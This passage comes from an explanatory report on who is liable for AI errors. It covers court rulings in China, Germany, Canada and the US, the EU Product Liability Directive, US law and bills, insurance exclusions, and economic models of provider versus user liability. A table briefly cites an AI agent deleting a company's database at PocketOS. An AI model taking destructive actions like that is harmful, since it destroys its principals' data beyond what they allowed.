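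The court held that the promise didn't bind the provider, because the chatbot was not its agent and Liang could not reasonably rely on such a statement. It then classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so fault liability applied. A user in such a case must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm, according to Sixth Tone, a news site covering China.

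The provider had three duties. For illegal content, the court expected strict review. For content that was merely inaccurate, the provider had to display the system's limits prominently and use industry-standard accuracy measures. The court found that the provider had done both, with notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and several layers of technical safeguards. It also found that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

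A provider can therefore get legal credit for giving users a general warning, even though such warnings have had weak effects in experiments and may prevent little harm. But the Hangzhou court didn't treat a warning as enough by itself. It would also hold providers to higher technical standards for systems used for medicine, psychological counseling or emotional companionship.

### What Google's AI Overview told people about two publishers

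A Munich court has given the fullest judicial answer to the checking defense. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Searching for both produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices.

The overview accused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanding money from people who had already paid, and changing names to make themselves hard to identify. Six days later, another version accused the publisher of billing people for services after phone calls that never happened. Google's AI had mixed in information about other companies. The source it listed first was a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher.

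On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. The court awarded no damages because the publishers had asked for an urgent order rather than compensation.

Google relied on rules that Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had developed for ordinary search results. Under those rules, a search engine is usually liable for what it links to only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation of the law. The court reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet and a search engine can't investigate every page written by strangers.

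The Munich court refused to extend these rules because it considered the overview Google's own statement. The overview answered the question in its own wording, arranged the accusations under its own headings and included advice on what to do. "Above all", it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party able to influence its algorithms.

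PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists as a third ground that the publishers would otherwise have had no protection. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites for claims those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have been responsible for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. In the judgment, the court uses this argument to explain why the lenient rules for search engines shouldn't apply, not to show that the overview was Google's own statement.

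The court also thought the reasons behind those rules didn't apply to AI Overviews. People can use the internet without the overviews, because the ordinary links already help them find information. And Google can check an overview without contacting third parties, by comparing the text with the pages the AI used.

### Why the chance to check did not excuse Google

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users could check the overview against its linked sources and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that both might be true, but replied that someone who makes a false statement generally remains liable for it even if others could disprove it with more research.

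German courts already apply this principle to newspapers. Many people see only the front page, so a headline that makes a complete claim can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The court considered an AI Overview similar because it made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and read all the links.

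The court cited no data on what users do, but the very low click rate that Pew measured supports the comparison with headlines. A defense based on checking would have made the publishers' reputation depend on readers who rarely open the links and have little reason to do so for the publishers' sake.

A more prominent warning might weaken part of this reasoning, because Google could then say that the overview did indicate that it might be unreliable. But the principle about statements that other people could disprove doesn't depend on a warning, and the claims would still have appeared in none of the sources.

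The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Their lawyer emailed Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The text had changed by the time of the hearing, but the court thought the earlier claims could reappear in it.

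The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first was to ban the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. The second was to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained this claim, and a court can't ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

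*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said in June it would appeal. No appeal decision was publicly known by early December 2026.

### How other German courts have ruled

Another German court has since followed the Munich court. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who learned in August 2026 that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with longer AI-written texts, had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He complained to Google the same day and his lawyer complained again in September, but Google declined to act. On September 24 the regional court in Aachen banned the statements and remarked that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

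That would be a system-level safeguard, since Google could do it once for everyone who searched for the doctor's name. But it would help only after the victim had found the error, and the same AI could miss the error again if it rechecked.

A consumer association sued a beauty clinic that had deployed a chatbot, relying on unfair competition law. The chatbot had told people that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed any specialist training. In May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm (OLG Hamm) ordered the clinic to stop making such claims.

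The clinic said that its chatbot worked autonomously and had received only accurate text from its website. The court regarded the chatbot as a tool that the clinic controlled, as shown by how easily the clinic fixed it after the complaint with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The judges thought the clinic should have anticipated such an obvious question and taken these steps before launching the chatbot.

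The clinic also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles. The court replied that there was no evidence that this was generally true, and that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if customers distrusted it. The judges offered no research for their view of customers, but it fits better than the clinic's with experiments in which people followed most of an AI's wrong answers.

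The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

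Two earlier rulings point in a similar direction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* notes that Frankfurt's regional court accepted in September 2025 that Google could in principle be liable under competition law for a false AI Overview. The court dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false. Later that month, Hamburg's regional court applied personality rights, which protect a person's or organization's reputation, to the chatbot Grok's made-up claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

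A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company complained that Google's AI texts mentioned its brands while pointing people to cheaper imitations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports that the court refused to treat the texts as Google's own commercial communication because users understand them as summaries of other websites. Grünecker prefers this approach and worries that the Munich one could greatly increase providers' liability.

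The two rulings may be compatible. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) points out that the Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them, whereas Munich's contained invented claims. The Berlin case also concerned trademark use rather than falsehoods. It is therefore poor evidence that a German court would excuse a false overview because users could have checked it.

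### Why the courts disagree

| Decision | Who sued | Legal basis | Did the chance to check help the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A customer who lost money | Negligent misrepresentation | No |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A third party with no proven loss | Defamation, which required fault | Yes, because of the warnings and because the reader wasn't misled |
| Hangzhou Internet Court | A user with no proven loss | Fault liability | Partly, because warnings counted towards reasonable care |
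| Munich Regional Court I | Two third parties whose reputation was at risk | A right to stop false statements, with no fault required | No |

The courts applied different laws to very different facts, so the table doesn't show that Canada and Germany are stricter than the United States and China. Warnings helped the provider only in the two cases where the person suing had not proved any loss. None of the four courts had to decide whether a prominent warning would excuse a provider whose chatbot had seriously injured someone.

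Air Canada's chatbot also answered questions about the airline's own fares. Customers can reasonably expect a company to know its own rules, and the company can test its chatbot on them. A general chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so it is harder to say that its provider should have prevented a particular mistake.

The argument that "the user could have checked" is even weaker when the error harms a third party, because the person who suffers the loss is not the one who failed to check. Unlike a user who skips a check, the publishers and the doctor in Aachen had not chosen to take the risk.

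### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make it easier to claim compensation for some AI errors. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and replaces a directive from 1985. The new directive explicitly defines software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A deployer can count as one too, for example if it sells the system under its own name.

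Liability is strict, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by showing that it was careful. But the injured person must still show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People aren't entitled to expect a chatbot to never make mistakes, and the directive sets no maximum error rate.

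Proving a defect would be very hard for someone who can't see inside the system, so the directive helps in two ways. If the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
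- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage

The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

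A recital, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the directive, states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider whose medical chatbot gives dangerously wrong doses therefore couldn't defend itself merely by pointing to a warning that "AI can make mistakes". Companies also can't use their terms and conditions to exclude this liability.

A company could still owe less if the injured person had a chance to check the AI's output. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if that person's own fault contributed to the damage. A provider might argue that someone who ignored a specific, prominent warning was partly to blame.

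The provider can't use the carelessness of others to reduce what it owes an injured person. Suppose a defective AI scribe adds a drug to a patient's record, the doctor signs the note without reading it, and the patient is injured. The provider still owes the patient the full amount, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. When the injured person is a third party, the directive therefore comes close to ruling out the user's chance to check as an excuse.

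### Losses the directive does not cover

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial loss and damage to someone's reputation.

| AI error | Could the directive cover the loss? |
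|---|---|
| An AI scribe invents a drug and the patient is injured | Yes |
| An agent deletes the only copies of someone's family photos | Yes |
| An agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | No, because a company can't claim |
| A chatbot misstates a refund rule, as at Air Canada | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An AI summary accuses an honest publisher of fraud | No, because the harm is to its reputation |

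If the four main cases had arisen in the EU under the new rules, the directive would not have helped any of the plaintiffs. Moffatt lost only money, Walters and the Munich publishers complained of harm to their reputations, and Liang had no proven loss. They would have had to rely on national law, as the publishers did.

Even an injury might fall outside the directive if wrong information caused it. In the *Krone* case (C-65/20), an Austrian newspaper advised people with rheumatism to cover the painful area with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product under the old directive, because the advice was a service and was unrelated to the physical newspaper.

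The new directive keeps part of this distinction. A recital says that information is not a product, and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A provider could argue that its chatbot's health advice is also information. If a chatbot gave the horseradish advice from *Krone*, the words and the injury would be the same.

An injured user could reply that a newspaper only carries text that somebody else wrote, whereas a chatbot's software produces the answers itself. Bad advice would then be a sign of defective software, just as a wrong dose would be for software that controls an insulin pump. The directive partly supports this view, because it treats some digital services, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system, as part of a product.

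The second argument seems stronger when software calculates an answer for one person or carries out an action, and weaker when a general chatbot explains a home remedy. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide when the argument applies, and until it does, the provider of a general chatbot can't be sure whether it applies to its product.

The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove some claims based on fault, including claims for losses that product liability doesn't cover. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

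The Product Liability Directive also needs national laws to take effect, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass them. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there can't sue a private company directly under the directive. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the person might have a claim against the state for the delay. Someone injured by an AI system that was on the market before December 9 will usually rely on the older rules, unless a later update substantially changed the system.

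### Design defects in American law

The United States has no equivalent national law, but people can sue over a defective design under state law. In the best-known AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

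The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The case was also about a harmful relationship with a chatbot rather than a false answer. It matters for AI errors because a design claim depends on whether the company could reasonably have made the product safer, which puts less weight on whether the user should have been more careful. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says warnings are not a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

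The distinction between an app and its ideas leaves a gap much like the European one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products because they are technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might be similar. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer about mushrooms is more like the encyclopedia or the chart.

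### Section 230 and AI answers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. It is the main reason people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. The protection doesn't cover anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

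Section 230 is a poor fit for hallucinations because it covers information provided by someone else, and no one else provided the accusation that ChatGPT invented against Walters. The law's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that they didn't intend it to protect what generative AI produces. OpenAI didn't base its defense against Walters on Section 230, and Character Technologies didn't invoke it when asking the judge to dismiss Garcia's case.

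The protection is more plausible when AI repeats a falsehood from a source. For example, Google's AI presented Thomas Germain's imaginary hot-dog-eating championship as real, but it got the story from his blog. Google could argue that Germain provided the information and that a summary isn't very different from the snippet below an ordinary search result. A plaintiff could reply that the AI helps to create something new, because it leaves out context, combines sources and rewords the result. American courts have not settled when a summary stops being somebody else's information. The Munich court faced a similar question and gave most weight to the claims that appeared in no source.

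### The AI LEAD Act and the FTC inquiry

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. People could sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. Deployers could be liable too, for example if they substantially changed a system. Companies couldn't use contract terms to make users give up these rights.

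The bill goes further than the EU's directive by covering financial and reputational injury. Someone in Moffatt's or Walters's position might therefore be able to use it, though they would still have to prove a defect and a loss. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic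 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company broke the law. To punish a company, the FTC would have to show an unfair or deceptive practice, such as advertising an AI system as more reliable than it is. A wrong answer from the system wouldn't be enough by itself. A disclaimer is a limited defense in such a case, because the FTC has long held that fine print doesn't correct a misleading headline claim.

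## How liability rules change the behaviour of providers and users

The prospect of having to pay court-awarded compensation can change how providers and users behave before any harm occurs. A provider that expects to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them, and a user who expects to pay has a reason to check the AI's output. But a rule that makes one of them more careful can make the other less careful.

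### The cheapest way to avoid harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. A precaution that prevents an expected loss of $100 is worthwhile if it costs $10 but not if it costs $200. Losses should therefore usually fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, because that person or company will then take the worthwhile precautions out of self-interest.

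*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes that courts ask who was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. With AI, the provider and the user each have part of the relevant knowledge. A provider can measure how often its system gets drug doses wrong, which a user can't do, but it doesn't know which user is about to give a dose to a child.

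Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that looking for a single cheapest avoider assumes that either side could prevent the accident alone. Often both can reduce the risk, and the best result requires some care from each. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. One remedy is to make the injurer pay only if the victim took reasonable care. Shavell shows that this gives both sides the right incentives, provided that courts demand the right amount of care.

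### A worked example

Suppose a professional uses an AI system to advise clients, and each error that gets through costs a client $1,000. The system is wrong in 10% of uses. The provider can cut this to 4% by spending $20 per use, but users can't see whether it has done so. A user's check costs $30 and catches 60% of errors. Whoever is liable pays the client in full.

**If the user is liable**, the provider doesn't improve the system, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. Without a check, the user expects to pay 10% × $1,000 = $100 per use. A check costs $30 and misses 40% of the errors, which lowers the expected cost to $30 + 10% × 40% × $1,000 = $70. The user therefore checks, and the total cost is $70.

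**The provider is liable.** The user has no reason to check. The provider expects to pay $100 per use without the improvement and $20 + 4% × $1,000 = $60 with it, so it improves the system. The total cost is $60 per use.

**The provider is liable only if the user checked.** A user who skips the $30 check expects to pay at least $40 in damages, even if the provider has improved the system, so the user checks. The provider then expects to pay $40 without the improvement (10% × 40% × $1,000) and $36 with it ($20 + 4% × 40% × $1,000), so it improves the system. Their combined expected cost is $36 + $30 = $66.

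If a check costs only $10, nobody behaves differently but the ranking changes:

| Who pays for the harm | Total when a check costs $30 | Total when a check costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| User | $70 | $50 |
| Provider | $60 | $60 |
| Provider, if the user checked | $66 | $46 |

When a check costs $30, the provider can avoid the harm more cheaply than the user, and the best result is for the provider to act alone. The conditional rule does worse because it makes users check too much. Once the provider has improved the system, a check prevents only 4% × 60% × $1,000 = $24 of harm, but the user still pays $30 for it to avoid $40 in expected damages.

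A court could avoid this by requiring a check only when it costs less than $24. The totals would then be $60 and $46, the lowest possible in each case. But the court would have to know the error rate, the catch rate and the cost of checking for the task in dispute.

Splitting the damages equally can leave the provider with too little incentive to improve its system. If a check costs $10, the user would still check, but the provider would have to spend $20 on an improvement that reduces the harm by $24 and saves the provider only $12. It would therefore leave the error rate at 10%, and the total cost would be $50.

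### When it helps to make the professional pay

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes a more detailed version of this problem. In its model, a professional chooses between a safe option, such as an established drug, and a risky one, such as surgery. The risky option benefits the professional but may seriously harm the client. An AI system recommends one of the two. Its recommendation is right if its information is sound, but no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating.

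The provider can spend money to make sound information more likely, but nobody outside the company sees how much it spends. The professional can pay to check a recommendation, which exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. If the client is harmed, the professional's reputation suffers some damage, whoever pays the compensation.

If the professional is liable, they make the right decisions about when to use the AI and when to check it, because they bear all the consequences. But the provider invests nothing in accuracy. If the provider is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional may follow the AI carelessly. Making the professional liable can therefore be the better rule only if it gets them to check. If they still wouldn't check, the rule only removes the provider's reason to improve the system.

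The researchers illustrate this with a case in which the risky option is worth 4 to the professional and has a 30% chance of doing 20 of harm to the client and 4 to the professional's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. Their formulas give the following behavior for a professional who is liable:

| How often the AI's information is sound | What the professional does |
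|---|---|
| Less than about 14% of the time | Ignores the AI |
| About 14% to 89% | Checks before following a recommendation to take the risk |
| More than about 89% | Follows the AI without checking |

If the provider is liable instead, the professional in this example never checks, because the possible damage to their reputation is too small to outweigh the benefit of the risky option.

With these numbers, making the professional liable is better until the information in the basic system, before any extra investment, is sound about 65% of the time. Above that, making the provider liable is better. Between 65% and 89%, a liable professional would still check, but the provider's investment is worth more than the checks. The numbers are invented, so they don't show where real AI systems stand. But in the model, the direction of the shift, from professional to provider liability, doesn't depend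 on these particular numbers. This implies that a rule that suits unreliable AI may need replacing as AI improves.

Making the provider liable can lead some professionals to avoid an AI rather than use it recklessly. A professional who cares a lot about their reputation may realize that they won't bother to check the AI's output if someone else pays for the errors, and so decide not to use it. If they had been liable themselves, they might have used it and checked it.

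### How better checking can weaken the provider's incentive

A provider that pays only for errors that get past the user has less reason to improve its system when users catch more of them. In the worked example, suppose a new interface raises the share of errors that a $10 check catches from 60% to 80%. Under the conditional rule, the provider then expects to pay $20 per use without its improvement and $8 with it. The improvement costs $20 but saves only $12, so the provider leaves the error rate at 10%.

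More errors then reach clients, even though users catch a larger share of them. Uncaught errors rise from 1.6% of uses (4% × 40%) to 2% (10% × 20%). The total cost still falls from $46 to $30, because the provider no longer spends $20 on each use.

De Chiara and colleagues show that the provider can also cut its investment even when this raises the total cost. It considers the damages it will pay but ignores the effect on the professional, who must do the checking and whose reputation suffers when a check fails.

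### What the model leaves out

The model has one provider, so it can't show whether competition would push companies to improve accuracy. It assumes everyone can pay for the harm they cause and leaves out contracts that split losses between the provider and the professional. It also gives little weight to disclaimers, although the researchers acknowledge that these may remove some legal responsibility.

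A more serious limitation is that the professionals in the model correctly predict how accurate the AI is and check its work whenever that is worthwhile. Real people often trust AI more than they should. The Alabama lawyer kept citing nonexistent cases even though he faced punishment for it and his opponents had warned him. If many professionals behave like him, making them liable will produce less checking than the model predicts, which strengthens the case for making providers liable.

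The model's result also depends on accuracy being hard to observe. De Chiara and colleagues find that if everyone could observe it, making the professional liable would produce the best result. In the worked example, if users could see that the provider had cut the error rate to 4%, the improvement would save them $30 per use when a check costs $30, and $24 when it costs $10. They would pay more than the $20 that the improvement costs, so the provider would make it without being liable. Reliable public error rates could therefore partly replace provider liability.

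### The case for making companies pay

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that companies should be held responsible for what their AI says and does. They welcome the Munich judgment against Google and compare AI with employees. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, and a doctor who gives dangerous advice is liable for malpractice. If AI were exempt, a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software, even if the software made more mistakes.

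This argument applies most clearly to a deployer such as Air Canada, which chose to let a chatbot speak to its customers. It is less helpful for deciding how the airline and the chatbot's provider should divide the cost. A deployer that pays the customer can demand a better system or a refund from the provider, but only if it has enough bargaining power.

Liability can also make people more willing to use AI. Schneier and Sanders discuss plans by Visa and OpenAI for agents that make purchases, and ask why anyone would trust such an agent if Visa wouldn't take responsibility for an unwanted purchase. A company that expects few mistakes can afford to accept that responsibility.

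They accept that some AI lawyers and doctors might become unprofitable if their operators had to pay for mistakes, and write, "We're OK with this outcome." Shavell's theory partly supports them. Under fault liability, a provider that has taken reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to limit how often people use the product. In the worked example, the improved system costs the provider $20 per use and still does $40 of harm. A use worth only $50 to the customer is worth less than its total cost of $60, but under fault liability the provider could still profit by selling it for $30. Strict liability would raise the provider's cost to $60 and end that use.

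### The case against

Withdrawing a service can also be a loss, because providers don't receive all the benefits of what they offer. Suppose a free health chatbot does each user $100 of good and $60 of harm a year, but earns only $10 per user from advertising. If its provider had to pay for all the harm, it would shut the chatbot down, leaving each user $40 a year worse off. Some users might have no doctor to ask instead.

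A provider that stayed in business would probably raise its prices. Customers would in effect be buying insurance with the product, and unless the provider could charge risky users more, people who used it to plan meals would help pay for claims from people who used it to draft contracts. Providers might also refuse more questions, since a court is more likely to hear about a harmful answer than about a refusal that left someone without help.

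Evidence from small aircraft in the United States supports some of these worries. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some people bought homebuilt planes, which have more accidents. Recession probably also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole decline.

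AI may be less vulnerable to this problem, because people don't keep using the same model for decades. But if liability made the best chatbots expensive, some people might switch to a free model that makes more mistakes and has no company that could pay compensation.

### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

It is usually hard to tell whether users become careless when someone else is liable, because a change in the law affects companies and customers at the same time. The General Aviation Revitalization Act, an American law of 1994, came close to separating the two effects. It ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old. Manufacturers couldn't redesign planes they had built 18 years earlier, so any sudden change in safety at that age probably came from pilots and owners.

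Helland and Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents became less likely when the right to sue ended. Tabarrok put the reduction at about 13.6% in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

An earlier working paper, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008), puts the drop at about 11% and describes the tests in detail. The economists used records of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They first looked at what happened when the law passed and immediately removed the right to sue over most of the fleet. They then looked only at planes that turned 18 in later years and found a drop of almost the same size. When they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, they found no drop.

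Pilots and owners also changed their habits. They flew much less at night, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often, even though the risk of dying in a crash had already given them a strong reason to be careful.

The result shows that liability can make users less careful, but not that it reduces safety overall. The study deliberately held the manufacturers' efforts constant, so it didn't measure whether the threat of lawsuits had led them to build safer planes. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an AI provider can also change a product that people are already using.

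If accidents fell by 13.6% without liability, they had been about 16% higher with it. If provider liability similarly made AI users careless enough to let through 16% more errors, the provider could cancel this out by making 13.6% fewer errors, a far smaller improvement than OpenAI has reported between some of its models. AI users may respond more or less strongly than pilots.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit may be weak

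All these arguments assume that a company which causes harm will probably have to pay for it. In the worked example, the provider's improvement costs $20 per use and prevents $60 of harm. If only one client in ten receives compensation, the improvement saves the provider $6, so the provider doesn't make it. Users don't check either, because the law doesn't make them pay. The total cost is then $100, higher than under any of the three rules when courts enforce them fully. The provider will improve the system only if it expects to pay for more than a third of the harm.

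Many AI errors do a little harm to each of many people. If a chatbot costs a million people $50 each, the total is $50 million, but few of them will spend days trying to recover $50. Moffatt took Air Canada to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, and the case became famous because such claims are unusual.

Proof is another obstacle. People may not realize that an error caused their loss, and a chatbot may give a different answer when they ask again. Moffatt had a screenshot, but someone who acted on a spoken answer, or on a search summary that has since changed, may have nothing to show a court.

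Contracts can reduce what a company has to pay. Terms of use may cap damages, require private arbitration or rule out class actions, which let people with small losses sue together. These terms can't bind a third party who never agreed to them or exclude liability under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

A contract can also move liability towards the company best able to prevent the harm. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise, called an indemnity, can attract customers and commit the provider to investing more in prevention. Microsoft's promise covered only copyright, but a similar promise for false answers would be a stronger sign of confidence than a disclaimer.

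AI companies do face more lawsuits. AI-related suits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher (cited in Insurance Journal, 2026). But most concern matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. Deployers may be causing little harm, or the people they harm may not be noticing it or suing.

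### Insurers are excluding AI

Companies usually buy insurance against liability. Until recently, ordinary policies often covered harm from AI because they didn't mention it, which insurers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that this worries insurers because one faulty AI system can approve a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims at once, and because they have few past losses from which to estimate the risk.

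In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions by April.

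Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. These filings allow an insurer to use an exclusion, but they don't show how many policies contain one. An executive at the Insurance Services Office's parent company told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the exclusions. Many policies still don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warns that this could lead to disputes over claims.

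An insurance exclusion can strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to prevent errors. A large company that loses its cover must pay for the harm itself, which gives it more reason to be careful. But a small company can lose only what it owns. If it has $1 million and its AI does $10 million of harm, it goes bankrupt and 90% of the loss falls on other people, including victims who may go without compensation. The company therefore has too little reason to prevent the harm.

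Exclusions also remove a source of pressure to adopt safeguards. An insurer that covers AI errors can charge less to a hospital that keeps recordings with its AI-drafted notes, or refuse to cover an agent that can delete backups. If it excludes AI, it has no reason to ask about either. McMullin expects that some insurers may cover the risk for a higher premium. This would probably reduce errors more than a blanket exclusion, if insurers could get good enough data to set the price.

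### Whether rulings have changed AI products

There is some evidence that legal complaints lead companies to fix particular errors. Before a court had ruled, the beauty clinic in Hamm corrected its chatbot and Google's summary about the two Munich publishers changed. Neither change would necessarily prevent a different error about someone else.

Companies have also made larger changes. In February 2024, soon after the decision against Air Canada, Ars Technica noticed that the airline's chatbot seemed to have disappeared from its website. In late 2025, while facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Publicity and pressure from regulators may have mattered as much as the lawsuits.

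No published study appears to have measured an AI product's error rate before and after a ruling. Researchers could do so for the Munich judgment by running the same German-language business searches from Germany and Austria, and counting the false accusations that appeared in each country before and after the ruling. A larger fall in Germany would suggest that the ruling made a difference. However, this comparison would miss the effect if Google improved its summaries everywhere at once.
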